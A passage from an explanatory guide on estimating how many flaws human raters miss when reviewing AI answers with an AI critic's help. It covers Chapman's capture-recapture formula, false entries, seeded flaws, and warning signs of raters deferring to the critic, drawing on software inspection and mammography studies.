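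Two independent lists can still underestimate the number of flaws when some are much harder to find than others. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. When 20 of the defects were very hard to find and both inspectors had average ability, the median estimate was only about 13. Both inspectors found mainly the easy defects, so their lists overlapped heavily. The estimate for AI answers is therefore best treated as a minimum. Estimating style, factual and security flaws separately should reduce the problem, because flaws within each group are more alike.

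El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives 59.5 for the blind lists above and still produces an answer when the lists have nothing in common. They suggest using it mainly to decide whether a document needs another inspection, for which a rough estimate can be good enough. For example, if inspectors have found 20 of 30 defects but the estimated total is 24, they seem to have found 83% when they have found 67%. Both figures are above a target of 57%, the average share of defects that inspections find, so the decision to stop is the same.

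False entries instead make the estimate too high. If 10 of the critic's 40 flaws aren't real, and none of these is on the person's list, the correct estimate is 30 × 30 / 20, or 45, rather than 60. Human lists can contain many false entries too. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts checked a sample of the passages that annotators had marked as errors and found nothing wrong with slightly more than half. Before the developer makes an estimate, someone has to remove false entries and decide when two differently worded entries describe the same flaw.

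A developer can check the method on batches with planted flaws. Software researchers had to do the same, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). Eick's group first applied capture-recapture to 13 reviews without knowing the true number of defects. Briand's group later put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents, so it could compare the estimates with the true numbers.

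### Routine checks and warning signs

Seeded flaws are also useful in everyday labeling, because raters' habits can change after the first test. Zouhar and colleagues included 12 spoiled translations in every 100. At that rate, a rater who judges 500 answers sees 60 seeded flaws, enough to estimate the rater's detection rate to within about 13 percentage points.

Obvious errors make poor checks. They show only that a rater is paying attention, and the translators became warier of the AI's marks just after seeing one. Seeded flaws should resemble those the critic tends to miss. Some critiques should also contain a false complaint, to identify raters like the translator who accepted 79% of the false marks. The developer should keep all these test answers out of the training data, since the chatbot didn't write them in that form.

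The procedure's ordinary records can show where more checks are needed. If a rater's first lists get shorter over several weeks while the final lists stay the same length, the rater may be leaving the search to the critic. It is also a warning sign if a rater nearly always changes verdicts toward the answer with fewer complaints, or never adds anything in the search by flaw type. The developer can compare these patterns with that rater's work on pairs for which no critique was coming.

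Agreement between raters can also be a warning sign that one is influencing the other. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of Scottish mammograms. The second reader started blind but could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Of the ten readers who could be tested, four had significantly different levels of agreement with their partners when reading first than when reading second. Agreement was also higher when the first reader was the more experienced of the two. Raters may likewise agree more with a critic they regard as more expert than themselves.

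However, de Vries and colleagues found no link between how much two readers agreed and how many cancers they detected. A suspicious pattern in the records is therefore a reason to give a rater more seeded flaws, but it doesn't prove that their labels are bad. The developer should also repeat the four-arm test when the critic changes or the raters have gained several months' practice, because practice changed the effect of AI help in Jain and colleagues' experiments.
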